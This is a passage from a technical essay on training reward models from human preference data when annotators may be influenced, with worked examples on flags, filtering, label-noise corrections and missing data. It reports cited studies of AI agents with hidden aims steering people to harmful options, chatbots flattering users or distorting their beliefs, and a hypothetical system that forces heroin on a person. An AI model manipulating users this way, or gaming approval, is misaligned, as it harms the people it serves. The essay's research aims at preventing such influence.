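At first the system has little information about human behaviour but assigns a probability of more than 90% to people disliking heroin, so it leaves the person alone. It then learns exactly how people behave when heroin has been forced on them and when it hasn't. Because the system assumes that people always act rationally on their preferences, only one of the preferences it considers fits this behaviour: the person strongly wants heroin if someone has forced it on them, and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Satisfying a strong want scores 2 and satisfying a mild one scores 1, so the system forces heroin on the person, a much worse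 decision than it made when its predictions were less accurate.

A commenter on the post points out that "the drug replaced their preference" and "they always had a preference that depends on the drug" predict identical behaviour, though most people would choose the first description. Another comment describes a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. A person could sensibly avoid that drug before the first dose and seek it afterwards.

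An influence flag does not remove this ambiguity. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add a yes-or-no variable that records whether an AI system has overridden the person's behaviour, which amounts to a perfect flag. This rules out the explanation that the person is rational and has one unchanging preference, since their behaviour differs between the two states. Three explanations remain:

- The person is rational in both states and wants different things in each.
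- The person isn't acting on their wants in the overridden state, but their wants changed too and happen to match what they do.
- The person wants the same thing throughout, and the override stops them from acting on it.

Anyone who filters flagged comparisons, or sets the flag to "not influenced" when scoring, has decided not to act on what people want in the influenced state. That decision rests on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because no amount of observed behaviour can establish it. They do not think such assumptions are arbitrary, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational and so must share some of them.

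Knowing how a person decided can help show what they want. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. She would call in either case, though the two goals are opposites. Knowing whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's confidence would show which goal she had.

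The equivalent for annotators is to ask for their reasons, but these may be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses and then justify their choices. The justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked 200 times, and they failed to notice in 91% of these cases. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of how Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, was shown a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet and praised its accuracy.

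### When the influence deserves to count

Sometimes a chatbot influences users by teaching them something. If it explains compound interest and the user then prefers a different savings plan, the later choice is the better guide to what they want. Carroll and colleagues mention tutoring and therapy as services whose main value may be in changing how people think. A flag that marks every change of mind during a conversation would include these cases along with manipulation.

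People can find it hard to tell whether an AI has influenced them for better or worse. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people rate options in hypothetical dilemmas before and after talking to an AI agent, which was either neutral or had a hidden aim. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, people who talked to the neutral agent switched to the best option in 28.2% of cases and to a harmful option in 12.8%. With the simpler of two manipulative agents, they switched to the best option in 11.7% of cases and to a harmful option in 42.3%. Yet 86.4% of people found that manipulative agent helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. The researchers could separate good influence from bad only because they had decided in advance which option was best.

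Sober choices also vary in quality. According to psychological research reviewed in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people judging quickly tend to rely on obvious features such as fluency, while people who have had time to reflect may also consider consequences and long-term goals. A calm annotator who skims two responses about bereavement may give them less thought than a grieving reader does. In that case, treating the annotator's choice as the standard would make the reward model worse.

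Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment for AI systems that can change people's preferences, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | The system can gain by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
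| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Early preferences can become locked in |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
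| Myopic reward | The person at the current step only | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, is still worthwhile |
| Privileged reward | The person in one state that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose that state, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | The person in every state they could reach | Each must find the system at least as good as inaction, which often leaves only inaction |

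The sober preference is a privileged reward. One of their examples shows how this can fail even when the chosen state seems reasonable. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves only his original preference will push him into poetry and keep him there. Derek lacks the experience that would change his mind, even though he is not drunk, flattered or under pressure when he forms this ambition.

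ParetoUD suggests using flags more cautiously, by trusting only the rankings that hold in both states, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does. The reward model could safely learn that the correct bill is better, but it would learn no ranking of candour and flattery. This would not help the developer with flattery, which may be the problem they collected flags to address.

The case for favoring the answer a person gives without the flagged influence is strongest when they would endorse that choice in either state, and much weaker when the influence was a good argument that changed their mind. A developer who uses one flag for deception, grief and learning is making several different value judgments at once.

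### Asking the same people in both states

An experiment could determine which of the three models is true. The same people would compare the same pairs of responses both sober and influenced, and would see some pairs more than once in each state. Half would start sober and half influenced, so that the effect of practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the influence.

The next table shows what each model predicts if everyone has a settled sober answer and the reliability weight is 1/6.

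| Model | Two influenced answers to the same pair agree | Influenced answer agrees with the person's sober one |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Reversal | 72% | 17% on every pair |
| Different preference | About as often as two sober answers | At most 50% on the candour pair, up to 95% on the arithmetic pair |

The repeats within each state matter because people change their answers even when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons across three to five sessions and twice within each session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often on harder comparisons. A developer who retested flagged comparisons without measuring this baseline would count ordinary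 inconsistency as influence.

The same seems to be true of AI responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses and then judged the same pairs again three days later. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences.

No published study appears to have run the full experiment on pairs of AI responses. The closest evidence comes from research on addiction. Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, studied 29 patients on methadone, a medicine that replaces heroin. The patients bid up to $15 for snacks and household goods, with a chance of buying them. Most did this twice, once soon after a dose and once about 24 hours after their last dose, when their craving was stronger.

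When patients craved opioids more, they bid more for items they associated with drug use, but not for other items they found equally desirable. A bad mood did not have this effect. The increase with craving was also larger for larger quantities. This pattern fits a different but orderly preference, and random or reversed answers would not produce it. However, the sample was small, and the effect was only just statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two sessions.

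The study also shows that a flag could easily mark the wrong state. Craving was weaker soon after the dose, when the patients had more of an opioid in their bodies, so a flag for recent opioid use would have marked the session in which craving distorted their choices less.

*Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review, describes an earlier experiment with a similar design. Thirteen patients in treatment for opioid dependence chose between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later, four times soon after taking their medicine and four times in withdrawal. In withdrawal they were less willing to wait for either money or heroin, at every size of reward. Another 13 people started the study but did not continue. As the review's title suggests, other experiments on deprivation have not all found the same effect.

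Sabour and colleagues' experiment is closer to how chatbots influence people. Participants rated the same options before and after a conversation, and those who talked to a manipulative agent moved towards the option it was secretly promoting. Random answers would not have shifted consistently towards that option. But everyone gave their uninfluenced ratings first, and the researchers did not test whether people returned to them later.

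If influence lasts, someone who has sobered up or left the conversation may still not give the answer they would have given before, so a developer should collect some sober answers before the influence begins. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that talking to an AI changed people's later preferences. Because a choice made immediately afterwards may reflect only what is freshest in mind, the study followed people who used AI daily for a month. Wu cites experiments in which people who had unknowingly defended a swapped choice later came to favour it. The retest should also hide people's earlier answers, since Wu's participants would probably have confirmed almost anything they believed they had chosen.

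Some changes would remain open to interpretation even after a well-designed retest. Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what mattered most to them, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices, even though some participants gave hundreds of answers.

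## What happens when flags are wrong

Even when everyone agrees that an influence should not count, some flags will be wrong. In the worked example, the flag misses 40% of influenced comparisons (60% recall) and wrongly marks 10% of uninfluenced ones (the false-flag rate).

The next table varies both numbers for the candour pair. The sober preference is 80%, and ordinary training would give 65%. The last column shows how far the flag appears to move the score gap. A conditioned model would learn this apparent shift and might apply it to other topics. The true shift is 2.23.

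| Flag recall | False-flag rate | Filtering | Loss weight of 1/2 | Shift learned by conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 71.2% | 2.23 |
| 90% | 10% | 77.7% | 70.1% | 1.64 |
| 60% | 0% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 1.83 |
| 60% | 10% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 1.19 |
| 60% | 30% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.58 |

How well filtering works depends mostly on recall. Raising recall from 60% to 90% brings the result almost six points closer to the sober preference, while removing every false flag brings it less than one point closer. A loss weight of 1/2 is less sensitive to missed and false flags because it relies less on the flag, but its result is further from the sober preference in every row.

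Conditioning gives the same answer as filtering on this pair, but false flags cause it an additional problem by putting sober people in the flagged group, which makes the effect of influence look smaller than it is. With the example's flag, the model learns only about half the true shift, so it would correct too little on any topic where it relies on a shift learned from other topics.

False flags cause errors with reliability weights too. If a developer treats the flag as perfect and sets the weights to 1/6 for flagged comparisons and 1 for the rest, the reward model learns 70.5%. This is worse than filtering, because training treats most of the 70 sober choices in the flagged group as reversals.

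The same flag can also work much worse on one topic than on another. In the earlier example, distressed people made 190 of the 200 bereavement comparisons. A flag with 60% recall would miss 76 of these, and a 10% false-flag rate would leave 9 of the 10 comparisons made by calm people. After filtering, 89% of the remaining comparisons would still come from distressed people. If distress lowers the share choosing A from 80% to 30%, filtering raises A's overall share only from 32.5% to 35.3%.

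### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can do better than filtering. The flag marks a quarter of all comparisons, so if x is the share made by influenced people,

0.60x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.25,

which gives x = 0.30. It follows that 16% of unflagged comparisons and 72% of flagged ones come from influenced people. Now let s and m be the shares of sober and influenced people who choose A. The recorded shares are 72% and 44%, so

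0.72 = 0.84s + 0.16m
0.44 = 0.28s + 0.72m.

Multiplying the first equation by 4.5 gives 3.24 = 3.78s + 0.72m. Subtracting the second leaves 2.80 = 3.50s, so s = 0.80. Substituting this into the first equation gives m = 0.30. These are the true shares. The calculation works equally well on the arithmetic pair, where it gives 95% and 90%, because it requires no assumption about how influence changes people's choices.

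The closest published work on wrong flags concerns fairness. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that must treat two groups alike when records of group membership are unreliable, for example because survey respondents hide their identity. It uses the same two mixture equations. If α and β are the shares of each recorded group that belong to the other, the recorded difference between the groups' averages is the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β. Here that factor is 1 − 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.56, so the true difference of 50 points between sober and influenced people appears as 28 points between unflagged and flagged comparisons.

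There is a larger literature on errors in the labels themselves. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that labels flip at known rates, which may differ between the two classes. They combine the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its opposite so that the errors cancel on average. On one synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels wrong. The same idea gives a corrected loss for the candour pair:

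1.29 × (average loss on unflagged comparisons) − 0.29 × (average loss on flagged comparisons).

This is smallest when the reward model predicts 80%. But the minus sign is risky in a large neural network, which could keep lowering the total by making its predictions of the flagged choices worse. A safer design gives the model one head for sober scores and another for influenced scores, then trains the mixture of their predictions to match the recorded choices. For an unflagged comparison, the predicted chance of A would be 0.84 times the sober head's prediction plus 0.16 times the influenced head's. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) similarly estimates the error rates, then trains with a corrected loss.

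The correction makes the result more sensitive to chance. With 1,000 comparisons, the corrected result has a typical error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for filtering with a perfect flag. If recall fell to 30%, the typical error would rise to 4.3 points. When recall equals the false-flag rate, the flag contains no information and the equations have no unique solution.

### When the error rates are unknown

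Self-reports often have only one kind of error, because many drunk annotators will keep quiet but few sober ones will claim to be drunk. If there are no false flags, everyone in the flagged group is influenced, and the unflagged group is a mixture of influenced and uninfluenced annotators. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples. Lamy and colleagues give the example of a form on which patients without a medical condition readily say so, but some patients with it leave the question blank. With no false flags, the developer can read m directly from the flagged comparisons and needs only the recall to find s.

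Even a single error rate is hard to estimate. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most, if not all, existing corrections for label noise need the error rates, and that estimating them requires extra assumptions, clean labels or several noisy labels for the same item. It calls this the bottleneck in using such methods.

*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) shows how the data can put an upper limit on label error rates. Suppose the false-flag rate is the same everywhere, and the flag marks only 4% of arithmetic comparisons made at the start of a session. The false-flag rate can then be at most 4%, since some of those flags may be correct. If the developer is confident that almost nobody in that group was influenced, 4% is also a good estimate of the rate.

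Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, give conditions under which the recorded data determine both the true groups and the share of contamination in each sample. Their motivating problem is distinguishing neutrons from gamma rays when nobody can obtain a pure sample of either. They require that the two contamination shares add up to less than 1, and that neither true group is a mixture of the other and something else. Exactly one solution satisfies both conditions, and it separates the groups as far as the data allow.

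Sober and influenced people are not that different, but a developer who applied this method to the choices on the candour pair alone would conclude that 100% of sober people choose candour and 0% of influenced people do. The method could still work if the developer had more information about each comparison, such as breath-test readings that only a sober person or only a very drunk one could produce.

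### When flagging depends on the answer

All these corrections assume that influenced people are equally likely to be flagged whichever response they choose. Suppose instead that flattery makes people less willing to admit being influenced. All 90 influenced people who chose the candid response A flag themselves, but only 90 of the 210 who chose the flattering response B do. Recall is still 180/300, or 60%, and the false-flag rate is still 10%.

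The 120 influenced comparisons that the flag misses are now all choices of B. Filtering leaves 504 choices of A among 750 comparisons, or 67.2%, hardly better than the 65% from ordinary training. Among flagged comparisons, A's share rises to 58.4%. Solving the same two equations with these numbers gives 69.7% for sober people and 54% for influenced people. Both figures are wrong but look plausible, so a developer would have no reason to doubt them.

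The error can also go the other way. If flags come from regret, people who chose flattery may be the only ones who flag themselves. Suppose 180 of those 210 people flag themselves and none of the 90 who chose candour do. Filtering then gives 79.2%, which is almost exactly right, but only because the flag happens to remove about the right number of choices for B. The correction gives 95.4% for sober people and −6% for influenced people. A negative share is impossible, so in this case the developer would at least know something was wrong.

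In research on learning from positive and unlabelled examples, labels are "selected completely at random" when every positive example is equally likely to be labelled. They are "selected at random" when the chance depends on recorded attributes, and the chance for a given example is its propensity score. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives the example of a sick person whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on their income and how bad their symptoms are. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) found that weighting by propensity gives better predictions than assuming that every positive example has the same chance of being labelled.

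The choice between A and B is also recorded, so a developer can include it as an attribute. In the example where flattered people stay quiet, recall is 100% among influenced people who chose A and 43% among those who chose B. Using these two rates instead of the single 60%, the correction returns 80% again. These rates are hard to find. FA-DPO and RW-DPO estimate reliability from the training data and have no independent record of who was influenced.

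Some dependence is impossible to correct. For example, embarrassment might affect both what people choose and whether they admit to being influenced, and no dataset records it. According to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), modelling is impossible when labelling depends on unobserved variables, unless those variables become available.

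### Flags on real conversations

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations is the best evidence on how flags might behave at scale. The screening step passed about 110,000 of the study's 1.5 million conversations to the main classifier. The classifier rated the potential for distortion, along with four conditions that could make influence more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

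Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

False flags are a serious problem because influence is rare. If 0.076% of conversations were influenced, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others would produce more false flags than true ones. Filtering would still remove very little sober data, but a reward model conditioned on the flags would learn the supposed effects of influence mostly from sober people. Flags are more useful on topics such as relationships, where influence seems to be more common.

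Sharma and colleagues compared their main classifier's output with 350 ratings that a human gave to 50 conversations, and the levels matched exactly 74% of the time. Their screening model removed 78% of 5,000 user-rated conversations, including 12% of those in which the main classifier found something moderate or severe. The screener's misses add to the main classifier's. If the main classifier caught 80% of influenced conversations and the screener removed 12% of those, overall recall would be about 70%.

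These tests don't provide the numbers needed for the correction. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included extra severe cases in the human-rated set, so its error rates may not apply to ordinary conversations. The only standard of truth is the human rater's judgment of the potential for influence, since nobody asked the users what had happened to them. The researchers also didn't report whether the classifier made more mistakes when users liked the response.

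That last question matters because users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The average approval rate was 79.8% across 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and the rate was higher for all three kinds of distortion potential. The pattern was similar across subjects. Users choose which conversations to rate, so the figures may not describe typical users.

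The classifiers also checked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. In the 1.5 million conversations, they found distorted beliefs in 0.048% and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments. Some users had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even when they had lost money or damaged relationships as a result.

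Approval differs between these groups partly because the classifiers treated expressions of regret as one sign of a distorted action, and users who express regret can be expected to rate the conversation poorly. The classifiers also processed only one conversation at a time, so they would miss anyone who realised their mistake later. Even so, a flag based on regret would mostly miss deceived users who are still pleased with the response, and misses of that kind made both filtering and the correction fail in the worked example.

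### Influence that people do not notice

Asking people directly has the same weakness. In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps. Nine participants did not object to any swap at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants who described the trick had still missed most of their own swaps. A self-report at the end of a session might therefore show that something happened but not which comparisons it affected.

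Swapping a response differs from flattering someone, and Wu did not ask participants whether anything had influenced them. But if people can overlook a reversal of their own choice, a developer shouldn't expect them to notice a gradual change in what they find convincing. Self-report is better suited to states people can feel, such as illness, tiredness or pressure from an employer, provided they feel safe admitting them. For flattery and deception, a developer needs evidence from the conversation or from a later check of the facts.

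It also matters which comparisons the flags miss. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the recorded choices. A small reward model changed its preference on 23% of pairs when the reversed choices were those with the clearest winners, and on 40% when they were the closest. The second figure is almost as high as the 44% that resulted from reversing half of all choices at random. If influence mostly affects close decisions, flags that miss those decisions will leave the most harmful errors in place.

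Accuracy tests barely detect this. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of choices were reversed at random. Its average score gap halved when about 16% were reversed, and a larger model's halved at about 33%.

### Whether a reward model favours flagged responses

The behaviour that the classifiers were built to detect hardly changed in frequency when Sharma and colleagues picked the best of up to 32 responses using a reward model trained for Claude. To build this test, they generated 3,600 conversations in which a user might, for example, ask the model to confirm a dubious belief or make a personal decision for them. They kept the 360 that most often drew such behaviour from a model instructed to show it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the responses without that instruction, and another language model judged which ones supported a distortion.

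For comparison, Sharma and colleagues also tried two artificial reward models, one that always chose distorting responses where possible and one that always avoided them. The real reward model's results stayed close to the rate for a single random response. If it had favoured distorting responses, its results should have moved towards those of the first artificial model.

This is somewhat reassuring, because approval of such responses in user ratings did not lead to a strong preference in the reward model. But the reward model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result is weak evidence about one trained mainly on users' choices. The reward model also didn't discourage the behaviour. Preferences in both directions can average out to near zero, and the published examples include several in which the distorting response scored higher.

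In one of these, an overwhelmed user who had not eaten asked the AI to decide what they should do next. A response that gave orders scored 0.838. Another, which gave much the same advice but asked which option felt more doable, scored −0.139. The judging model counted only the first as supporting a distortion. Many people would see nothing wrong with giving an overwhelmed person the direct answer they asked for, so a flag based on this definition could mark a reasonable preference as influenced.

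The judging model also sometimes gave different verdicts on responses with no apparent difference. Sharma and colleagues think the true effect may be smaller than they measured. However, purely random mistakes by the judge would normally shrink a difference, for the same reason a noisy flag does, so they could also have hidden a real preference.

### Response time as a substitute

Annotation tools can record how long people take to choose, which makes response time an attractive replacement for a flag. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use it to measure how strongly someone prefers one response. In their model, evidence for the two options builds up gradually, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. A large difference in value leads to a quick decision and a small one to a slow decision. With a threshold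 of 1 and a difference in value of r,

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)) and average time = tanh(r) / r,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The average time is 1 when the two options are equally good, and it falls as the difference grows. Reading time comes on top of this. Sawarni and colleagues show that using both choices and times gives more accurate rewards than using choices alone, in theory and in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

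Their model also shows why response time is a poor sign of influence. For the candour pair, sober people would take 0.87 on average and influenced people 0.94. For the arithmetic pair, the figures are 0.61 and 0.73. The averages differ more between pairs than between sober and influenced people, so a slow answer mostly indicates a hard comparison. If flattery turned an 80% preference for A into an 80% preference for B, the average time would not change.

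Response time has also worked poorly as a measure of preference strength in real data. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models to give larger score gaps to comparisons that the same annotator had decided more quickly. On simulated data, this matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons, but response time performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that annotators' other tasks, such as explaining each choice, lengthened the recorded times and hid the relationship. Simpler annotation tasks might therefore give better results.

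Agreement between annotators was more useful. Four people had judged each comparison, and using their agreement as the measure of strength raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 points. But annotators can agree and still have been influenced. If only one of the four is drunk, their choice may differ from the others', but a flattering response could win over all four.

Timing may still help detect exhaustion or inattention, for instance when someone answers faster than they could have read the text. It is much less likely to detect influence that leaves people confident. In Wu's experiment, participants who had not noticed a swap spent about as long justifying the response they had not chosen as justifying their real choices.

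### Estimating flag errors from an audit

The most direct way to learn a flag's error rates is to check a small sample of comparisons thoroughly. For intoxication, the developer could give a breath test at the time of the choice. For deception, they could investigate whether the AI's claims were true and whether the person believed them. For flattery, they could have several people read the conversation, and could also ask the original person to choose again later, though the influence may have lasted.

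The sample should include both flagged and unflagged comparisons, and cases where each response was chosen. In the example where flattered people stay quiet, an audit that measured only overall recall would find 60% and lead the developer to a figure of 69.7%. The next table shows what a full audit would find in the same example.

| Group | Comparisons | Influenced | Share sober |
|---|---|---|---|
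| Flagged, chose A | 146 | 90 | 38% |
| Flagged, chose B | 104 | 90 | 13% |
| Unflagged, chose A | 504 | 0 | 100% |
| Unflagged, chose B | 246 | 120 | 51% |

Multiplying each group's size by its sober share gives 560 sober choices of A and 140 of B, so A's share is 80%, which is correct. The developer could use the sober shares as loss weights. Ordinary loss weights failed in the worked example because they treated choices of A and B alike, but the sober shares weight them differently. If the developer audited 50 comparisons from each group, random sampling would typically add an error of about two percentage points.

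An audit that is too small can badly distort the correction. In the original example, where flagging does not depend on the answer, a developer who estimates recall from 100 comparisons known to be influenced could easily be ten points too high or too low. The correction would give 76.7% if the developer believed recall was 70%, and 86% if they believed it was 50%.

The sober shares in the table apply only to the candour pair. On arithmetic, choosing the wrong answer would be much weaker evidence of influence. Recall and false-flag rates may carry over better across topics, but the developer should check this by auditing a few topics separately, including any where influence is especially common.

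Recall is hard to measure when influence is rare. If 1% of comparisons are influenced and the flag catches 90% of them, only about one in 1,000 unflagged comparisons is a missed case. A developer might audit 1,000 unflagged comparisons and find none. They are more likely to find missed cases if they sample more heavily from subjects or sessions where influence seems likely, as long as they weight each group by its true size when calculating the error rates.

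Several imperfect flags can partly replace an audit. Three flags can mark a comparison in eight possible patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns are enough to estimate the share of influenced comparisons and each flag's false positive and false negative rates. This works only if the flags' errors are independent and each flag is better than chance. Self-reports, regret and low ratings would not be independent, because all three miss people who were deceived and never found out.

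## What happens when flags are missing

Developers can see which flags are missing, though they can't tell by looking which ones are mistaken. Flags easily go missing, such as when people skip an optional question about their state, a company adds the question halfway through a project, or its phone app leaves the question out. Developers have to decide how to interpret a blank, and the best interpretation depends on why the flag is missing.

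### Three reasons for a blank

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when it is safe to ignore the process that left gaps in a dataset. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, whose traditional names are easy to confuse:

- Missing by chance ("missing completely at random"). A server fault erases half the flags, so comparisons with blanks are just like the others.
- Missing for a recorded reason ("missing at random"). The night shift's annotation tool rarely asks about influence, and the dataset records the time of each choice. Blanks are more common at night, but among comparisons made at night they occur by chance.
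- Missing because of the influence ("missing not at random"). Drunk people skip the question about drinking. More generally, the chance of a blank depends on the missing answer itself, or on something else that the dataset doesn't record.

### What each option does by default

A developer who never thinks about blanks still makes a decision about them, because the training code has to treat them somehow.

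| Option | What simple code does with a blank | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering that deletes comparisons marked "influenced" | Keeps the comparison | The person was not influenced |
| Filtering that keeps only comparisons marked "not influenced" | Deletes the comparison | Nothing about the person, but the comparisons left must be typical |
| Loss weight | Gives it the full weight of 1 | The person was not influenced |
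| Reliability weight | Gives it the weight of an unflagged comparison | Influence is as rare as among unflagged comparisons |
| Conditioning | Enters 0, the usual code for "not influenced" | The person was not influenced |

The two filters give the same result when every comparison has a flag, but when a flag is missing, one keeps the comparison and the other drops it. The default treatment of missing flags is especially easy to overlook in conditioning, because developers often fill empty cells with zeros when they prepare data. The comparisons with missing flags then train the reward model under the same setting that the developer will later use for scoring.

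### The worked example with half the flags missing

Suppose a fault erases half the flags in the worked example by chance. That leaves 125 flagged comparisons, 375 unflagged ones and 500 blanks. People chose the candid response A in 270 of the unflagged comparisons and 325 of the blanks. If the developer filters and reads a blank as "unflagged", the reward model learns

(270 + 325) / (375 + 500) = 68%.

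Dropping the entries with missing flags gives 270/375 = 72%, the same as with complete flags. But the dataset is smaller, so the typical error due to chance rises from 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points.

Now suppose instead that 80% of influenced people and 40% of sober people leave the flag blank. Only 24 influenced and 378 sober people remain among the unflagged comparisons, and 240 influenced and 280 sober people are behind the blanks. Reading blanks as "unflagged" gives 65.7%, hardly better than the 65% from ordinary training. Dropping them gives

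(378 × 80% + 24 × 30%) / 402 = 77.0%.

Dropping comparisons with a blank flag as well as flagged ones works better than the complete flags would have, because a blank is now also evidence of influence. Influenced people made 46% of the comparisons in each group, and the flag would have missed many of these influenced people.

The opposite can happen if sober people see no reason to answer. If 80% of sober people and 40% of influenced people left the flag blank, dropping the blanks would give 61.8%, which is worse than ignoring the flags. Treating the blanks as "unflagged" would give 69.1%. Dropping the blanks is therefore not a safe general rule.

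For the case where flags are missing for a recorded reason, suppose the reason is the time of day. Half the comparisons happen at night, when half the people are influenced, and half happen by day, when a tenth are. The flag is missing from 90% of night comparisons and 10% of day comparisons. The next table compares the options in all three cases. For a single pair of responses, conditioning gives the same results as filtering. The reliability weights are still 0.87 for unflagged comparisons and 0.40 for flagged ones.

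| | Missing by chance | Missing mostly at night | Missing because of the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, blanks read as unflagged | 68.0% | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| Filtering, blanks dropped | 72.0% | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| Loss weight of 1/2, blanks read as unflagged | 66.4% | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| Loss weight of 1/2, blanks dropped | 68.0% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Reliability weights, blanks read as unflagged | 74.6% | 71.4% | 71.1% |
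| Reliability weights, blanks dropped | 80.0% | 85.6% | 86.1% |

The reliability weights overshoot in the last row because they assume that influenced people made 16% of the unflagged comparisons. Once the blanks are gone, the true share is only 6% or 7%.

Although dropping blanks looks good in the night example, 92% of the comparisons that survive the filter come from the day. If people who write at night have different preferences even when sober, the reward model will learn little about those preferences. The developer can restore the balance by weighting each surviving comparison by one over its chance of having a recorded flag. Each night comparison then counts as 10 and each day comparison as about 1.1, which returns the result to the 72% that complete flags would give. But the uneven weights make the result noisier, so the 415 surviving comparisons carry about as much information as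 151 equally weighted ones.

Comparing people's choices can partly test why flags are missing. If blanks arise by chance, people with blanks should choose A about as often as people with recorded flags, and in the first example both do so 65% of the time. When influenced people skip the question, the figures are 57% and 74%. The night example has a similar gap, but it disappears when the developer compares the two groups separately for night and day. A gap that remains is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the people with blanks were influenced, since they may just like flattery more. Finding no gap on one pair of responses doesn't prove the data safe either, because influence barely affects some choices, such as the one between a correct and an incorrect bill.

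### Four ways to use the blanks

Dropping records with missing flags discards what the reward model could learn from them about other topics. A developer has at least four alternatives. The next table shows the sober preference that a developer would estimate with each one in the worked example, where complete flags give 72%.

| Remedy | Missing by chance | Missing because of the influence | Main assumption |
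|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" as a third input value | 72.0% | 77.0% | Sober people who answer the question want the same things as sober people who skip it |
| The same, while hiding some known flags | 72.0% | 77.0% | As above, and hidden flags are like missing ones |
| Predicting the missing flags | 72.0% | 68.9% | A blank and a recorded flag are equally likely to mean "influenced" when everything else on record is the same |
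| Averaging over both values | 72.0% | 68.6% | As for prediction, and the model of each group's choices is right |

The simplest remedy is to add a third input value, so that the flag can be "influenced", "not influenced" or "unknown". The reward model learns how people's choices differ under each value, and the developer still sets the flag to "not influenced" when scoring. For a single pair of responses, this gives the same answer as dropping the comparisons with missing flags. But the model can also use those comparisons to learn preferences on other topics that everyone shares, such as a preference for correct arithmetic. This works even if the flags aren't missing at random. If people with missing flags tend to be influenced, the model can learn to associate "unknown" with a taste for flattery. However, "unknown" may come to stand for something else, such as using the phone app. If uninfluenced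 people on the phone app also prefer shorter answers, the model would leave that preference out of its "not influenced" scores.

Hiding some known flags makes this less likely. Each time training reaches a comparison with a recorded flag, the code has a fixed chance, perhaps 20%, of replacing the flag with "unknown". It draws again on the next pass, so the model eventually trains on most comparisons both with and without their flags. "Unknown" then covers a mixture of all kinds of people, and the model can still make sensible predictions when a flag is missing, which is useful for testing. But using the "unknown" setting for the final scores would bring back the bias of ordinary training.

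To predict missing flags, the developer trains a classifier on the comparisons that have them, using other recorded data such as session length, time of day and the text of the conversation. The classifier then estimates the chance that each missing flag would have been "influenced". The prediction should also account for which response the person chose. In the example with flags missing by chance, a quarter of the recorded flags are "influenced". If the developer marks a random quarter of the blanks as influenced, ignoring the choice, filtering gives 68.5%. But the recorded rate is 17% among people who chose A and 40% among those who chose B. Marking blanks at those rates gives the full 72%.

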